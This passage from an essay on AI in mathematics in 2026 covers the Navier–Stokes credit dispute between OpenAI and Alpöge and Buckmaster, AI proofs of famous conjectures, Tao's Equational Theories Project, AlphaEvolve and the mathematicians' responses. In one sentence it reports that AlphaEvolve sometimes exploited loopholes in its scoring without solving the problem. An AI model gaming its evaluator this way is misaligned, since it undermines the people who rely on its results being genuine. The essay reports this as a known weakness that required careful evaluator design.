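Most experts had been thinking about the version of the Navier–Stokes problem without an external force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying, "The most important problem is unsolved." Three mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's method could never work without a contrived force. Córdoba replied that all known fluids are under an external force, which is true, though gravity looks nothing like the force in the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just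 solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on 20 November.

I think the objection is a good reason to value the theorem less, but not to give the AI less credit. No human had proved C or D until September either.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster published his and Alpöge's results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own about 12 hours later. Both sides agree that OpenAI's effort began when its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and that the researchers later realised it was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

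Buckmaster suspects that more than a rumour may have reached OpenAI. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions. He also found it suspicious that OpenAI had solved the version with a force, since he knew of hardly anyone else working on it. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

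He alleges that OpenAI's Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, and that Bubeck responded to the prospect of Buckmaster going public by asking, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says the authorship discussion was about whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which Bubeck felt an Anthropic employee shouldn't author.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It concedes that de-identified data from their use of its products may have helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force, and says it offered them a joint announcement. Altman said the approaches appeared to be different. The difference is clearest for Euler, where OpenAI's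 result has no force. Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the methods for Navier–Stokes are similar.

The use of a force is weaker evidence of a leak than it may seem, because OpenAI says it gave all four statements to its agents, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public. But outsiders can't check what the model was trained on, and OpenAI can't rule out an indirect contribution.

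### The Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released over 700 papers, including an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Nearly all of the most famous AI results before then had been counterexamples or breakdowns, so one might have thought that AI was much worse at proving that something always holds. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

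A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." Two Lean organisations endorsed the proof the next day.

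Alpöge contributed more to this proof than OpenAI's staff did to Navier–Stokes, at least mathematically. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The most famous result of the year was therefore a collaboration, though the AI contributed much more than in the knot study, where the network found no part of the proof.

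It also came without a readable explanation. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### Tao's own assessments

Tao said in February 2026 that he was "a little bit surprised" by AI's progress, and in March he called it "ready for primetime". He was still talking largely about AI as an assistant. OpenAI's (2026) summary of his 4 March conversation with Mark Chen, its chief research officer, mentions literature search, writing code and attempting proofs.

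By September, Tao was worried about how AI solutions would affect mathematics. On the 3rd, five days before OpenAI's announcement, he wrote on Mathstodon that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes was increasingly realistic, and that it might appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances" (Tao, 2026). Late on the 7th, he described Alpöge and Buckmaster's method on his blog and said it was "very feasible" that someone would soon extend it to Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI's agents had already done.

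In the same post, Tao called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for understanding them. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *After Math*, a guest post on his blog, and argue that AI has not really solved Navier–Stokes. In their view, a solution needs a proof that is intelligible as well as correct, and OpenAI has so far given only an answer. This is a demanding definition of "solve", and people may yet extract the ideas from AI proofs. Tao could summarise the main ideas of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work after half an hour on the phone with Buckmaster, even though much of the write-up was dreadful. The philosophers' argument applies much better to the Riemann proof.

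Tao's plans for a public lecture at Caltech show how quickly things had changed. He was to give "Machine Assisted Proof" on 22 May, but postponed it to 9 October and changed it significantly because of recent events, as he explains in *Math 2.0* (2026). The new title was "Math 2.0", though Caltech's *AIM Public Lecture Series* (2026) still listed the old one, with an abstract much like the one from 2024. In the lecture, Tao criticised the "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems and described a future in which AI would help sustain the mathematical community and its understanding.

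He also spoke of "proof abundance". Proofs had been scarce for millennia, and in another talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he compares the change to genetics, where data was scarce until sequencing produced large amounts of it. But he said at Caltech that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved. In September, for example, OpenAI's agents started on all the open Millennium problems, and the company announced a solution to only one.

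## Large collaborations, many problems at once, and who directs the work

Tao also expected proof assistants to let larger groups work together. A mathematics paper rarely has more than about five authors, and he says this is partly because every author has to check the others' work or trust it. That quickly becomes impractical as the group grows, since the number of pairs of authors rises from 10 in a group of five to 1,225 in a group of 50.

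### Replacing trust with checking

A proof assistant removes much of this problem, because the organisers mainly need to check that a stranger's proof compiles. The stranger also doesn't need to understand the rest of the project, so Tao imagined "project managers" who would hand out the pieces to specialists.

The managers would write a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that lists the definitions and lemmas, sketches each proof and links every piece to its Lean version. Software turns this into a coloured diagram showing how the pieces depend on each other and how far each has progressed. According to Harris, Tao said in a London lecture in July 2024 that a project manager need not be a technical expert but should be a good "people person". He also hoped that members of the public could contribute, as they do in astronomy and biology.

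Mathematicians had already tried large online collaborations in the Polymath projects, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009. Anyone could post ideas about a research problem on blogs and wikis, but human moderators had to review the contributions and fit them together, which limited how large the projects could get.

A proof assistant can do much of the reviewing, but it doesn't divide the work into pieces. The PFR project had a complete proof to divide up, whereas with an unsolved problem, nobody knows yet which lemmas the proof will need.

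### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024 Tao launched a project to try out this way of working on new mathematics. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇ here, that combines any two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the participants set out to determine whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

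Some of these are easy. If a magma obeys *x* ◇ *y* = *z* ◇ *w*, all its products are equal, so it is commutative. To refute an implication, one needs a single magma that obeys the first law but not the second. Subtraction of integers obeys *x* = *y* ◇ (*z* ◇ (*x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*))), as removing the brackets shows, but it isn't commutative, so that law doesn't imply the commutative law.

More than 50 people took part. For PFR, Tao had posted lists of tasks in a chat forum and recorded by hand who had claimed each one. The new project automated this. Organisers posted tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, contributors claimed them by leaving a comment, and software made sure only one person held a task at a time. When someone submitted Lean code, the software compiled it and ran extra checks, and people reviewed it before adding it to the project. Buzzard's Fermat project later adopted the same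 system.

Computers found most of the answers, but language models contributed little. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying logical rules to equations, established the true implications extremely quickly. To refute the false ones, programs searched for counterexamples among small multiplication tables and simple formulas such as *x* ◇ *y* = *ax* + *by*. One table could refute many implications at once, since it might satisfy dozens of laws and violate hundreds of others. By 16 October 2024 the project had only 362 implications left to settle.

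The project took another six months to reach its main goal, on 14 April 2025. About two dozen of the false implications needed delicate, custom counterexamples, which people built, often with help from the provers. The hardest took several months to establish and formalize, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines from several contributors. About 37% of the implications were true.

Language models mostly helped to write code for the project's websites and to complete lines of Lean, though some participants had hoped they would generate many of the proofs. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law, but on most of the hard cases it and other models suggested nothing that the participants hadn't already thought of. The participants were using the public models of 2024 and early 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what later models could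 have done.

A much smaller neural network did better at a different task, predicting whether one law implied another. It was 99.7% accurate, and still 99.3% accurate when trained on only 1% of the pairs. These predictions are not proofs, but a prover could use them to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample first, which would be useful for the 57,882 laws that use the operation five times.

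Lean checked only about 600,000 of the 22 million answers, because compiling all of them would have taken too long. Ordinary programs derived the rest, for example by using the fact that if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The participants also studied the same question for finite magmas only, where one case and its mirror image were still open when the paper came out in December 2025.

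The project shows that strangers can produce new mathematics together if a proof assistant checks their work. But Tao and the other organisers picked a problem that suited the method. It came divided into millions of pieces, most of them easy, contributors needed only some general abstract algebra, and progress was simple to measure. Few famous conjectures have these features. Nobody had the proofs at the start, so contributors built up the blueprint as they found methods that worked. The project is therefore good evidence for Tao's argument about trust, but weaker evidence that a project manager can plan the solution of a hard problem and hand out the parts.

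Bolan and colleagues also mention a drawback of working so fast. They developed a sophisticated theory for one law, but simple finite counterexamples later made it unnecessary. If the counterexamples had come first, nobody would have found the theory. The team suspects that the automated provers settled other implications before anyone could look for a more interesting proof.

### Studying many problems at once

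The project also came close to Tao's forecast that mathematicians would study hundreds of equations at once, although its equations were algebraic and his example involved differential equations. In 2026 he compared this kind of work to population studies, whereas mathematicians have traditionally done case studies, which examine one problem in depth. With thousands of problems, mathematicians can ask which methods usually work and which problems no method solves.

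Tao tried this with a language model too. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), he and his colleagues applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most involved finding an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as a tight packing of shapes.

AlphaEvolve builds on the 2023 method of Romera-Paredes and colleagues, in which a language model repeatedly revises programs based on their scores. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, but a single call can produce a program that cheaply searches millions of candidates.

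AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, beat it on several, and fell short on others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, and on one inequality a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars. Users had to write the evaluators carefully because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

One problem concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible in a finite space with *p*³ points, where *p* is a prime. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every *p* that is one more than a multiple of four. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, formalized the proof in Lean. The improvement was slight because the two largest terms were already known. In four dimensions the proof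 was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

The researchers report that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a specialist in the problem than with anyone else. On a related problem in a plane with *q*² points, it at first removed only about *q* log *q* points from the full plane, but it found ways to remove about *q*^(3/2) after they told it this was possible. This fits Tao's picture of AI as an assistant, although the paper predates the autonomous solutions of 2026.

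Nothing comparable seems to exist for differential equations. None of the 67 problems concerns how a family of such equations behaves. AlphaEvolve works best when it can improve a score gradually, and there is no obvious score of this kind for whether a fluid's speed can become infinite. In 2026 people and AI systems extended one blowup method to a few related fluid equations. Tao had this sort of transfer in mind, but for hundreds of equations.

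### Crowds of people or teams of agents

Large human collaborations also exist outside Tao's own projects. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, online volunteers showed that the longest a program of a certain very simple type can run before it stops is 47,176,870 steps. This required analysing about 180 million programs, and the contributors wrote the final proof in Coq. Nobody seems to have counted such projects, but a handful of well-known examples is not enough to call them commonplace.

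By 2026, companies were using AI agents for much of the work that Tao had expected large groups of people to do. Anthropic's agents claimed small, precise tasks, much as the Equational Theories volunteers had done on GitHub, and relied on Lean to check the results. Tao was right about how to organise the work, but the contributors were copies of language models, and the people who chose the goals were mostly company employees. Companies can start thousands of agents in a day without having to find volunteers who are interested in the problem.

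Tao wanted large projects partly to benefit the people in them, so it matters who does the work. The Equational Theories Project welcomed contributors without graduate training in mathematics, but agents that formalize a theorem in 11 days leave little for such people to do.

By March 2026, Tao had begun to describe a different division of labour. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, suggest that some mathematicians may specialise in using AI assistants to prove results, under the direction of a senior member of a research group, while others use the growing literature to propose new questions. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose AI-assisted research labs in which people think together and carefully check what the AI produces. These groups would probably be much smaller than the large collaborations Tao forecast,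 but mathematicians would still choose the questions.

### Harris's critique

In December 2024, just before Tao's article appeared in print, Michael Harris asked who would control the technology. Harris conceded that Tao makes a pretty good case for it, but objected that he had left out the people who direct it. Tao writes that he sees no reason why a certain kind of automation won't be achievable "as technology advances". To Harris, this makes technology sound like a self-driving bulldozer, when in fact investors and executives decide where it goes.

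He also disliked the term "project manager", which he associates with corporations, and wondered why Tao hadn't written "orchestra conductor" or "team leader". He doubted that large projects would be as liberating as Tao hoped. Gaspard de Prony, who organised the mass production of logarithm tables, marvelled that the workers with the most limited intelligence made the fewest errors.

Harris's main complaint was that the article never mentions the tech industry's interest in profit and in a future automated arms race. It also doesn't discuss energy use. Harris wanted grant proposals for mechanizing mathematics to carry energy, carbon and water ratings, like those on new appliances. Tao did touch on both industry and energy in London, where he said academics couldn't compete with private companies in building the biggest models. He called for research, possibly publicly funded, on lighter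 models that could run on a computer in a lab.

The complaint about "project manager" is minor, but Harris was right that ownership of the models would matter. In 2026 OpenAI could decide to attack every open Millennium problem at once, which no university could have done.

Klowden and Tao discuss most of the subjects that Harris had found missing. They compare the AI companies to the railway builders and "robber barons" of the nineteenth century, and note that no large model has yet offset even its own consumption of resources. They also worry that only rich or well-connected research groups will have the best tools, and suggest a large, publicly funded AI system as a remedy. Harris might still object to their claim that AI is a natural evolution of human tools and that its arrival cannot be reversed, which again makes the technology sound inevitable, although Klowden and Tao think people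 can still influence how it is used.

### The Fields Medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Companies treat famous problems as benchmarks. For mathematicians, a solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had gained a new insight, which others could simplify and teach until it reached the textbooks. A solution is no longer a reliable sign of this if AI can produce it without the insight.

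The signatories also complain that companies rush out announcements without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. They fear that the mass production of "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. The theory that the Equational Theories participants would have missed is a small example of this risk. They also worry about students, who learn research by working on suitable problems.

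They say less than Harris about money and nothing about energy. But they agree with him on one important point, writing that the outcome depends largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", though they make no specific demands of those humans. Tao explained that they had chosen to publish quickly instead of consulting more widely. The declaration had over 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

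One of those responses came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections would "not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding or as a proof. He writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, but that this is also true of some human proofs. That is a fair answer to the worry about unreadable proofs, but it doesn't address the complaint about missing citations or explain why mathematicians should spend years tidying up a company's work.

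### Who sets the rules

In July, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Tao had urged mathematicians to take the initiative. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not". He described problem solving as a series of stages: a proof is found, checked, explained, accepted and used by other mathematicians, and eventually included in textbooks. AI had become good at finding and checking proofs, but engineers and physicists mostly use the textbooks that come at the end.

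Mathematicians have considerable power over the later stages because they run the journals and write the textbooks, but they have very little control over who works on which problem, since a company can start without permission.

In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, University of Chicago number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong, though he also sees tremendous ideas in them. But he would put the effort into hiring, publishing and training, because mathematicians have much more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies.

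Calegari's main example is the classification of finite simple groups. When Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete (somewhat prematurely), many mathematicians lost interest in the subject, even though it still had rich questions. Calegari thinks the same could happen to fields whose famous problems AI has solved, unless departments hire people who revisit the proofs and look for new questions. He also quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, who found that OpenAI claimed to have proved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

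Others have made similar proposals. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) asks committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to stay valuable, and then to reward them. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge candidates more by talks, discussions and mentoring and less by papers alone. The head of the French Mathematical Society thinks the profession is partly to blame for its situation. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) criticises the profession's growing number of prizes, hero worship and race to publish, and compares using AI to doping.

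Reforms like these would also help with a problem that doesn't come only from companies. Spielman (2026), in *The Big Reset in Mathematics*, describes people who use agents to collect conjectures from the web, feed them to other agents and post whatever comes out. If a posted proof is wrong, anyone with a correct one may feel obliged to find the mistake before publishing. If it is right but unreadable, whoever writes a clear version gets less credit. Hiring committees can give jobs to people who explain such papers, even though they can't stop others from posting them.
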